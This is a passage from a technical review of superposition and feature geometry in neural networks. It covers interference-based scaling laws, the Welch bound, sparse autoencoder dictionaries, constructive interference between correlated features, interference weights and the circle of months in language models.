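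Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from the features the network leaves out, so the loss depends on how common those features are. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. If the network represents only the first m features, the total frequency of the rest, and therefore the loss, falls as 1/m^(α−1). Other frequency distributions did not produce a clean power law.

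Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. If only feature j is active, the output for feature i is wrong by roughly the overlap between the two features, so the squared error is roughly the squared overlap, or 1/m. The loss should then be inversely proportional to the width m, whatever the feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues measured exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. Changing the average number of active features changed the size of the loss but not the exponent.

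The 1/m law fails when α is above about 1.5, where the fitted exponent rises to about 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the loss then comes from the rare features, which are crowded together with large overlaps, but they found this change by fitting and could not derive it. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks of different widths on 10,000 equally common features and found that the law held only above a critical width. This width grows slightly more slowly than the number of features active at once. Below it, some features had vectors of almost zero length, and the loss fell only slowly as the network widened.

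### The output vectors of four model families

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same geometry in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models by measuring each model's output matrix, which has one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation vector. By treating every token as a feature, they could read the feature directions from the weights without a sparse autoencoder. However, tokens are only a proxy for the model's features, and a feature such as "this text is in French" has no vector in the output matrix.

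All the token vectors were non-zero, and there were many more tokens than dimensions, so the models count as strongly superposed by the toy model's standard. Liu and colleagues rescaled the vectors to unit length and computed the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They described the data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line.

They fitted the loss on four collections of text as C/m^a plus a constant, where m is the model's width. C and a were the same for all models, while the constant was separate for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family of models from an influential study of scaling, they inferred the exponent from published figures. Loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as width to the power 2.52, so a is 0.88 ± 0.06.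 Token frequencies in ordinary text follow a power law with α near 1, for which the toy model predicts that a is 1.

The argument connecting these two measurements is rough. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token, rather than on squared error. Liu and colleagues assume that the final activation vector points exactly along the correct token's vector and expand the cross-entropy for small overlaps. The main term that depends on width is then a sum of squared overlaps. This assumption ignores any errors from the earlier layers.

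Depth is a further complication because wider models usually have more layers. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) model loss with one term proportional to 1/width, another proportional to 1/depth, and a third for training time. With the exponents fixed in advance, the formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla losses well, although Liu and Gore consider the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive because the range of sizes is small. In the Farseer family, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate their effects.

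Liu and Gore also describe the more common rival explanation, that the power law in the loss comes from power laws in the data. If a model learns common things first and their frequencies follow a power law, its loss also falls as a power law, with an exponent that depends on the data. An exponent near 1 fits the interference account, but Shi and colleagues conclude that this match does not identify the mechanism. A better test would change the overlaps in a language model while keeping its width and depth fixed, and check whether the loss changed by the predicted amount. Liu and colleagues could vary the overlaps in toy networks by adjusting weight decay, but they only compared existing language models.

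### The smallest possible overlap

A trained model might do better than chance by spacing its vectors more evenly than random ones. The Welch bound limits how much better it can do, and its proof is short.

Take v unit vectors in m dimensions, with v larger than m. Their Gram matrix has v ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to v. At most m of the eigenvalues are non-zero, because the vectors span at most m dimensions. For m numbers with a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal. Here that means v/m each, so the squared eigenvalues sum to at least v²/m. The same sum equals the sum of the squares of all entries in the matrix, which is v from the diagonal plus the squared overlaps. The squared overlaps therefore add up to at least v²/m − v. Dividing by the v(v − 1) off-diagonal entries gives

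mean squared overlap ≥ (v − m) / (m(v − 1)).

The largest squared overlap is at least the mean squared overlap, so the largest overlap is at least the square root of the lower bound on that mean.

The mean reaches the floor exactly when the non-zero eigenvalues are all equal, which makes the vectors a tight frame. The pentagon is a tight frame, and its squared overlaps average 3/8, the floor for five vectors in a plane. Another is 60 features arranged as 30 antipodal pairs in 30 dimensions. Each feature has a squared overlap of 1 with its partner and 0 with the other 58, so the mean is 1/59, which is again the floor. A set of vectors can therefore have the smallest possible mean squared overlap without being nearly orthogonal. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which several copies of the same perpendicular set reach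 the floor even though no readout could tell a feature from its copies.

The largest overlap also reaches its limit only if all the overlaps have the same absolute size. The vectors then form an equiangular tight frame. Three vectors at 120° form one, but the pentagon does not. In m real dimensions, such a frame can have at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors.

### Random directions are already near the floor

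The table compares the floor with the average overlap for random directions. The overlaps are root-mean-square values, and the last column is the difference between the mean squares.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Floor | Random | Gap in mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 0.130 | 0.183 | 49% |
| 50,000 | 768 | 0.0358 | 0.0361 | 1.5% |
| 50,000 | 4,096 | 0.0150 | 0.0156 | 8% |
| 50,000 | 9,000 | 0.0095 | 0.0105 | 18% |

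The best possible arrangement of v vectors in m dimensions has a mean squared overlap lower than that of random vectors by a fraction of about m/v. In a toy network with two features per dimension, a trained arrangement can therefore have half the overlap of a random one. With 50,000 token vectors in 768 dimensions, even a perfect arrangement would improve on chance by only 1.5%, which is too small to see in a noisy plot of overlap against width. The gap is larger in wider models, but random vectors would still produce a similar trend of roughly 1/m across several model families.

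The measurements that follow the 1/m law suggest that the output vectors spread over more dimensions in wider models, roughly in proportion to width. Vectors that spread evenly over only r of the m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of about 1/r, so if the token vectors of every model occupied the same 200 dimensions, their overlaps would not shrink as the models widened. The vectors in an untrained matrix of random numbers also spread over more dimensions as width grows.

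It may not matter for the explanation of scaling laws that random vectors have similar overlaps. Guo and colleagues approximate interference as random noise with a variance proportional to the Welch floor. When a model represents many more features than it has dimensions, this floor is nearly the value for random vectors. The approximation closely reproduces the losses of their trained networks, so overlaps could limit the loss without any special arrangement of the vectors. In the terms of the opening section, the models share a statistic, but it has almost the same value under the null baseline.

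### Toy vectors and equiangular frames

The spread of the overlaps is more informative than their average. In 768 dimensions, the absolute overlaps of random directions average 0.029 with a standard deviation of 0.022. In an equiangular tight frame of 50,000 vectors, if one exists, every absolute overlap would be 0.0358, so the standard deviation would be zero.

Liu and colleagues made this comparison in their toy networks for features with vectors longer than 1, which were generally the most common features. The variance of their absolute overlaps was mostly well below that of random vectors, especially when the features had similar frequencies. There were about m²/2 of these features, close to the maximum for an equiangular frame. Training therefore arranged the vectors more evenly than chance, though not in a perfect frame. When some features were much more common than others, the variance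 could be larger than for random vectors. Liu and colleagues think common features take up more room in that case.

They do not show that this carries over to language models. They computed the variance of the overlaps for each language model, as a step towards the mean square, but did not report a comparison with random vectors. The limit on the size of a frame does not rule out the same result in language models, since it allows 50,000 vectors in 316 or more dimensions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) provides better tests. It measures how much pairwise overlaps vary in language models, and also applies a looser criterion, whether the vectors spread evenly over a sphere.

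There is also evidence against an equiangular frame, in which all pairs of vectors overlap by the same absolute amount, so no vector has a few close neighbours. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) approximates each token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model's vocabulary, as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours. For most tokens, the weights are very similar in different language models, so the models share relations between particular tokens that an average over all pairs cannot reveal. Some tokens show no similarity, probably because their vectors still have the random values from the start of training.

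### Learned dictionaries are less even than random ones

For features other than tokens, the directions usually come from SAEs. Borobia and colleagues compared published SAE dictionaries with random vectors, using a measure related to the Welch bound. For each feature, they found the readout vector that returns the feature at full strength with the least interference from the others. They then averaged the squared interference and divided the average by the Welch floor. A ratio of 1 means the features are spread as evenly as possible for this kind of readout.

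Random vectors scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 trained matrices from five model families, including 24 SAE dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from a language model. These scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018, each higher than the random matrix of the same shape. Training had therefore made the directions less even than random ones, whereas it had made the common features in the toy networks more even. Because the measure uses the best possible readout, a high ratio does not by itself show that the ordinary cosines are larger than random ones.

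Most of the unevenness in SAE directions comes from what the model learned rather than from the SAE training itself, at least in the one pair of models that Borobia and colleagues tested. They compared two published sets of SAEs, trained in the same way on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and on a copy of it with random weights. At ten matching layers, the SAEs for the random copy scored between 1.0038 and 1.0065, while those for the trained model all scored at least 1.0105.

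Near-orthogonality among SAE features is partly a result of the extraction method. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares standard SAEs with one based on matching pursuit, which chooses dictionary entries one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. The overlaps between features in the standard dictionaries had a sharp peak at zero, while the matching-pursuit SAE could keep closely aligned features as long as they were not active on the same input.

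### Crystals and distractor directions

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for more specific structure in SAE dictionaries at three scales. All their experiments used one language model, Google's Gemma-2-2b.

At the smallest scale, they looked for what they call crystals, which are sets of four features that form a parallelogram, as when the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". They also looked for trapezoids, where the two steps are parallel but differ in length. They computed the differences between pairs of vectors and searched for clusters among those differences.

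Li and colleagues found "mostly noise" when they searched through SAE features. To find out why, they examined the model's own activations for word pairs with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. In the earliest layer, the differences between the paired words' activations varied mainly along a direction that tracked word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", while "Austria" and "Vienna" are about equally long, so the difference vectors from country to capital did not look parallel. Li and colleagues call such directions distractors. They removed them with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which keeps the directions with the most variation between relations relative to the variation within each relation. This made the clusters much tighter and the parallelograms and trapezoids more accurate.

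The improvement from LDA supports a claim about activations more than one about SAE features, because Li and colleagues did not demonstrate it on SAE features. LDA also requires labels for which word pairs share a relation, and it selects directions that group those pairs together. In a space with more dimensions than word pairs, it can separate even arbitrary groups. Rerunning LDA with the relations shuffled among the pairs would show how much of the improvement is real, but Li and colleagues do not report this control.

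### Lobes of features that occur together

The evidence is stronger at the intermediate scale. Li and colleagues took a layer-12 SAE with about 16,000 features and ran 50,000 documents through the model. They recorded which features were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens, then grouped features that tended to occur together, without using their directions. They call these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. One lobe was most active on code and mathematics.

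They then tested whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They regrouped the features by cosine similarity and measured how well the new groups matched the lobes. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level with shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. Chance cannot plausibly explain these results, but they do not measure how pronounced the lobes are, because even a slight tendency is highly significant across 16,000 features.

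Features can form distinct lobes even when their average overlap is nearly random. Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 dimensions, so random overlaps are typically about 0.021. Suppose the features form two equal lobes, and every overlap is 0.005 higher than chance within a lobe and 0.005 lower between lobes. This would raise the mean squared overlap by only 6%. But features in one lobe would have an average overlap of about 0.07 with a particular direction, and features in the other about −0.07. These averages are more than three times the size of a typical random overlap, so a classifier using that direction could assign nearly every feature to the correct lobe.

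Random directions are a suitable null baseline for testing whether geometry and co-occurrence are related, but they do not test whether the SAE created the relation. If an SAE splits one feature into several near-duplicates, these will point in similar directions and probably occur in similar documents, which would help the SAE pass both tests. An SAE trained on a randomly initialised copy of Gemma-2-2b, like the one Borobia and colleagues used for SmolLM2, would be a better control. Correlations in the data could also cause the model itself to represent related features in similar directions, as happens in toy networks.

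### The shape of the whole dictionary

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated the SAE directions as a cloud of points and measured its variance along each principal axis. A random cloud with no preferred direction would have almost equal variance along its main axes. In Gemma-2-2b, the variance along the first 100 axes fell approximately as a power of the axis's rank, with an exponent of −0.24 in layer 0, −0.47 in layer 12 and −0.25 in layer 24. The variance was therefore most uneven in the middle of the model. These exponents imply that the first axis has about nine times the variance of the hundredth at layer 12, compared with about three times at layer 0.

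This spectrum raises the average overlap. If unit vectors centred on zero had these variances over 100 dimensions, their mean squared overlap would be about 1/93 at layer 0 and 1/70 at layer 12, compared with 1/100 with equal variances. The power law was much weaker in the model's activations than in the SAE directions, and Li and colleagues leave its origin open. Part of it could come from the SAE.

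*The Geometry of Concepts* studied only Gemma-2-2b, and work on other networks only partly supports its findings. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined an SAE dictionary for the vision model DINO and found clusters of closely aligned directions, antipodal pairs and a concentration in fewer dimensions. This supports the general finding that learned dictionaries are clustered and lopsided, but not the specific lobes. The closest comparison for the middle layers is the ratio that Borobia and colleagues measured. In three sets of SAEs for Qwen models, dictionaries from the middle layers were the least even. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the ratio was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer. The pattern was less clear in SmolLM2 and in LFM2.5, a model that combines attention with convolutions, so a peak in the middle layers is not a general rule.

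## Interference between correlated features

The usual account of superposition does not easily explain the clusters in learned dictionaries. It holds that features overlap only because a layer has too few dimensions to keep them all at right angles, so which features overlap should matter little. In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Jake Mendel (2024) argued that it matters a great deal. Mendel reasoned that if a layer could be fully explained by listing its features and adding that any nearly orthogonal set of directions will do, a map of the directions would look like random scatter. But in maps drawn with UMAP, a method that places high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay near, features with related meanings sit together. Mendel also expected a more refined explanation to fail, in which the correlations between features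 determine everything else that matters.

Related features can overlap far more than random ones. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) examined a dictionary learned from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Features overlapped by around 0.15 when they belonged to the same category, such as colours, or often occurred together, such as "shiny" and "metal".

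The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also placed correlated features close together when they had too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal, but the correlations in their data were simple. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues used the same toy network with data that had the correlations of real text. They found that overlap between correlated features can help the network instead of harming it.

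### Ten thousand words in a narrow layer

Prieto and colleagues kept the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding prepositions and other function words. They divided the text into records, each a line or paragraph, and turned every block of 20 consecutive records into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, where an entry is 1 if its word occurs in the block. Each feature is therefore the presence of one word, and the experimenters know all the features in advance, as in the original toy networks.

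This gave 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples. A new block starts at every record, so neighbouring samples share 19 of their 20 records. Unless the split kept neighbouring samples together, the validation scores are weak evidence of how well the network would do on unfamiliar text.

As before, the network compresses each list f to m numbers and rebuilds it as ReLU(WᵀWf + b). For comparison, they trained a linear version without the ReLU.

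### When interference helps

The rebuilt value of feature i, before the ReLU, is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ, summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If the features are independent, the interference is only noise that the network has to keep small or filter out. But other active features carry information about fᵢ when they are correlated with it, so the interference can supply part of the correct value of fᵢ.

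For example, suppose every text in a collection mentions a cat, a dog or neither, and the word "pet" appears exactly when one of the animals does. These three features fit in two dimensions because the value of "pet" is always the sum of the other two. Place "cat" and "dog" 120° apart with "pet" midway between them, and give all three vectors a squared length of ⅔. Then "pet" has a dot product of ⅓ with each animal, and the animals have a dot product of −⅓ with each other. In a text about a cat, the value for "cat" is ⅔ from its own signal plus ⅓ from "pet", which makes 1. The value for "dog" is −⅓ from "cat" plus ⅓ from "pet", which makes 0. Every value is correct without a ReLU.

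The general argument takes two steps. The best linear autoencoder makes WᵀW the projection onto the m directions in which the data vary most, as in PCA. If the covariance matrix of the data has rank at most m, the data vary in no other directions, so the projection returns every input unchanged. Signal and interference must then add up to fᵢ, which gives

interference on feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ.

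fᵢ is measured from its average, and the bias adds the average back. The interference is proportional to the signal and always has the same sign, because ‖wᵢ‖² cannot exceed 1 in a projection. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

Constructive interference works only when the correlations hold. If a text mentions a cat without the word "pet", the network in the example returns ⅔ for "cat", ⅓ for "pet" and −⅓ for "dog". Real text never has an exactly low-rank covariance, so some errors of this kind always remain. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of them, so one network can combine constructive interference with filtering.

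Prieto and colleagues also distinguish linear from non-linear superposition. An overlapping feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it to a chosen accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. The cat, dog and pet features are in linear superposition, but an antipodal pair of independent features is not. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature in such a pair is present 5% of the time, a ReLU decoder explains about 95% of its variance. The best linear decoder explains only 50%, even if the features are far rarer. A linear probe can therefore miss much of a feature that the network represents.

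### Why compression and weight decay favour clusters

Constructive interference also works with smaller weights. When a network filters out interference, each feature's own signal has to produce the right output, so ‖wᵢ‖² must be close to 1, and the squared weights for n features sum to about n. For a projection onto m dimensions, the squared weights sum to exactly m, regardless of n. In the example, the three vectors each have squared length ⅔, for a total of 2. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total would be about 10,000 with filtering and 200 with projection.

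Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it favours projection, which places correlated features close together. A network can also reduce the penalty by dropping features, as Liu and colleagues' toy networks did when trained on independent features with weight decay. If the features are correlated, the network can do better by keeping them as short vectors, which reinforce one another and can still reconstruct much of the input.

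The two solutions being compared are ideals, and neither is fully achievable for real text. Two hundred directions do not capture all the variance of 10,000 words, and filtering cannot recover that many words from 200 dimensions without errors. Prieto and colleagues say they have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

### From a circle to opposite pairs

They first tested the argument on 12 artificial features arranged in a ring. To make an input, they chose a point on the ring and switched features on at random, with high probability near the point and low probability far from it. At their default settings, about four features are on at once.

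With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same solution as the linear one. It projected the features onto the main directions of variation, so neighbours on the ring overlapped positively and the weights formed a circle. Between six and ten dimensions, it arranged the features in antipodal pairs, while the linear network kept the projection. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction and the weights no longer formed a circle.

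Twelve features in antipodal pairs need at least six dimensions. The features in each pair were anticorrelated, so correlations influenced which features ended up opposite each other. The earlier uniform data had no such correlations.

Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment with features correlated along a figure of eight and over a sphere. Again, the two networks had similar Gram matrices when the layer had two or three dimensions and different ones when it was wider.

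### Clusters of words

The ReLU network with 200 hidden dimensions grouped WikiText words by meaning, with separate clusters for verbs, personal names and sports. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Both results are consistent with the argument about weights.

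The evidence is mostly UMAP plots, coloured by categories that a language model proposed for the 4,000 most frequent words and the researchers corrected by hand. Two other mapping methods gave similar pictures, but the researchers report no score for how clustered the words are and no comparison with chance. In the extended plots, weight decay was set to 4, whereas the same researchers used 0.05 for a small transformer. The two settings are not directly comparable, because the effect of weight decay also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, but the plots do not show that ordinary amounts would be enough.

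The two-layer transformer also developed clusters. However, its task was to list all the words that had appeared so far, which is again a bag of words, so this is not an independent test on language modelling. Clusters also appeared with blocks of 10 records from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

The amount of constructive interference also depends partly on how long the experimenters make the blocks of text. With longer blocks, fewer principal components account for 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder can reproduce more of the ReLU network's output.

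### What a cluster reveals about a word

The feature for "Beatles" shows both constructive interference and filtering. The network outputs almost nothing for "Beatles" when it is the only word in the list. But on real validation samples, the network explains more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. In 81% of the samples that contain "Beatles", the output for that word is more accurate than when the word stands alone, because related words raise the output. When the related words occur without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU usually keep the output for "Beatles" at zero.

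The drawback is that the network misses "Beatles" in an unusual context, because it has stored the topic and infers the word from it. "Christmas" is more common and has a longer vector, but its output is still only 0.2 when it appears alone. The rest of the output has to come from words such as "December".

A feature's meaningful position in a cluster is poor evidence that a network represents it accurately. Prieto and colleagues plotted only the words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance, and these also formed clusters. A network can place a word near related words even when it has too few dimensions to distinguish them.

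In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. A word counted as recovered if the decoder reached a score of 0.5. About 5,400 words were in neither group, presumably because the network did not represent them well enough. The figure of 522 is an uncertain measure of constructive interference because the definition of linear superposition requires only non-zero overlap. The count can therefore include common words that are nearly orthogonal to all the others and gain little from context.

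### Interference weights

Overlap between features also affects the connections a network uses to compute with them. If one feature writes a vector into the residual stream and a later feature reads from the stream along another vector, the dot product of the two vectors is the strength of the connection. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the network does not store it as a separate number. Every pair of features has a virtual weight, and in a narrow stream most of these weights cannot be exactly zero, even between unrelated features.

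*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, calls the unwanted connections interference weights and discusses two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between the network's virtual weights and those of an ideal network that has room for every feature. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone does not increase the loss.

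They trained two toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different seeds and compared the virtual weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. After longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights had more structure but still did not agree. The agreement is unsurprising because the useful weights in this network connect each feature to itself, and any network that represents a feature well has such a weight near 1. The disagreement is also expected because the features are interchangeable.

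The first demonstration in a trained transformer came from Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced the neurons with features from a transcoder, which is like an SAE except that it predicts a component's output from its input. They then wrote out all of the about 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and outputs.

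One of these weights, from the token "IN" to the token "utions", is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever the weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. If the virtual weights had been trained directly, making this one large would not have reduced the loss, so its size most likely comes from fitting too many connections into the residual stream.

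Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much removing it shifts the output probabilities, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the average loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, because other paths through the model outweighed it.

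Such ineffective weights are very common. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from about 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Helpfulness is much slower to compute, so they estimated it on a random sample of 7,765 weights. About 48% were helpful on average, about 40% were harmful, and the rest had no effect. Training had still kept the harm small, since the helpful weights together lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. The most effective weights were almost all helpful.

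These figures are compatible with the bag-of-words results because the two groups define "interference" differently. Prieto and colleagues count any contribution from one feature to the output for another. Turner and colleagues count a weight only if it is irrelevant or harmful, so interference in their sense can never be constructive. The help that "December" gives to "Christmas" is constructive interference under the first definition and an ordinary useful weight under the second.

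### Interference beyond angles

Two features can overlap heavily and still never interfere if no input contains both. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which a model can represent with the same dimensions because the two topics almost never appear in the same input. The angle between two features is therefore an incomplete measure of their interference.

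Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure for the features of an SAE that they call effective interference. It multiplies three quantities:

effective interference = overlap × how often both features are active × the average product of their strengths when both are active.

Suppose one pair of features has an overlap of 0.5 and is active together on one input in 100,000, while another has an overlap of 0.05 and is active together on one input in 100. If the strengths are equal, the second pair has 100 times the effective interference of the first, although its overlap is a tenth as large.

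One experiment used SAEs with 16,384 entries, 40 of them active at a time, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. During training, the total squared overlap between entries rose, while the total squared effective interference fell from an early peak. A researcher who looked only at cosines would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

The simplest SAE they studied shows why the two can move in opposite directions. It uses the same unit vectors to read the features and to rebuild the activations, and has no bias. If entries 1 and 2 are active with strengths z₁ and z₂ and overlap by ρ, reading entry 1 from the rebuilt vector gives z₁ + ρz₂, which equals z₁ only if ρ is zero. Training therefore pushes apart entries that are often active together, but not entries that never are.

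Most practical SAEs are less constrained. When the reading and rebuilding vectors were separate, entries that were often active together tended to overlap positively. Interactions between entries, counting positive and negative ones alike, then amounted to 40–50% of the energy (the average squared length) of the rebuilt activations. Costa and Tolooshams call an interaction constructive if it adds to this energy, but adding energy doesn't necessarily reduce the error. They therefore use "constructive interference" differently from Prieto and colleagues, and a high value by their definition isn't evidence that the overlap is useful.

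The design of the SAE complicates comparisons across networks. The same activations gave different overlaps between co-active features depending on whether the SAE had a bias or separate reading vectors. If two networks' dictionaries have similar overlaps, this may be partly because their SAEs share a design.

### When patterns recur across networks

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested how far correlations in the data determine which features overlap in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, as part of their work on transferable attacks. They trained small classifiers that compress the input through a narrow layer and then pick the class with the most evidence in the input. In one version of the data the inputs were independent, in another they were correlated in pairs, and in a third the classes formed a ring whose neighbours were often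 active together. For each version they trained ten networks from different seeds, tabulated the cosines between classes in each network, and correlated the tables.

| Correlations in the data | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Ring | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

These are shared relations in the sense of the opening section, because each row of a table represents the same class in every network. The networks share few of them when the inputs are independent. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) also found that toy networks with different seeds arrange the same features differently. But it compared individual neurons, and rotating the hidden space could alone produce that result.

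Copies of image classifiers matched each other about as closely as the toy networks with ring-shaped data did. Stevinson and colleagues trained five copies of each classifier on four sets of photographs, and the tables of cosines between classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, were close together. The experiment shows that the pattern is not specific to one seed. The copies had the same architecture and training data, so it does not test whether the pattern would hold in a different architecture.

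Increasing weight decay again had an effect similar to narrowing the layer. In a classifier with 384 dimensions, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2 reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance from 29 to 6. Networks of equal width can therefore compress their features by very different amounts.

Shi and colleagues caution that correlation alone does not determine the geometry, and the training objective also matters. In the toy classifiers, paired classes that were often active together ended up at right angles, whereas in the autoencoder, words that often occur together clustered. This is probably because the classifier has to tell two active classes apart, while the autoencoder can use one word as evidence for another.

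Some structure can form without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to classify the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe fitted to some cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of others. Networks trained on the same task could share this kind of geometry even if the correlations in their data differed.

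The evidence for language models is only indirect. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports that two small models share patterns of interference between unrelated features, and that these patterns also predict effects in larger models from other families. Overlap in training text could explain this just as well as anything about the architectures.

The more alike two networks are in their data correlations, compression and regularisation, the more similar their interference patterns should be, provided that their objectives are also similar. As Prieto and colleagues widened the hidden layer of the bag-of-words networks, the directions for the months became nearly orthogonal, while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. This suggests that if only the width changed, a small and a large model trained on the same text would differ most in the overlaps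 between features that are common enough to have nearly their own dimensions in the large model but not in the small one.

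## The circle of months

The circle of months, with January between December and February, is the best-known example of a shape that recurs across language models. The bag-of-words autoencoder in the previous section also produced one, which suggests that the circle comes from the statistics of text. There is now a mathematical argument for why those statistics produce a circle.

### Finding circles with a sparse autoencoder

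In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. Each entry in an SAE's dictionary has only one direction, so an SAE tends to cover a plane with several overlapping entries, which can differ between training runs. The researchers therefore grouped entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of the result.

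Engels and colleagues also tested whether each group was only a combination of simpler features. A group fails if it splits into independent features, such as latitude and longitude, or into features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. In GPT-2, they found weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the tests. Mistral 7B had circles of weekdays and months. Few other groups were interpretable, and they could not tell whether the models have few such features or the method misses them.

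The months are unlikely to appear in calendar order by chance, because there are about 20 million ways to order twelve items around a circle, ignoring the starting point and direction. Seven items have only 360 such orderings, so a search through enough planes could find the weekdays in order by luck. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the weekdays without choosing a plane. They averaged the activations for each weekday and found the shortest closed path through the seven averages, using all dimensions. The path passed through the weekdays in calendar order in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

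### What the models do with the circle

Engels and colleagues gave the models 144 prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 correctly, Mistral 7B 125, and GPT-2 only 10, so a model can represent the months in a circle without being able to do the calculation.

To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the starting month to a position on a circle. They moved the activation to another month's position and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane therefore holds most of the information about the starting month that these models use.

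Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers, rather than by rotating around the circle as some small networks trained on modular arithmetic do. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The addition happens around layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle at the final token until layers 22 to 25. These results are compatible with the earlier experiment, which changed the starting month before the addition took place, but they make it less likely that models learn the circle because they need it for modular arithmetic.

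There is also little evidence that the gaps between neighbouring points mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved it by at most 6.3°, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The weekdays are therefore better described as seven separate points than as a continuous ring.

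### From co-occurrence to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circle using word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Methods such as word2vec learn these vectors only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. Karkada and colleagues define a table of normalised co-occurrence:

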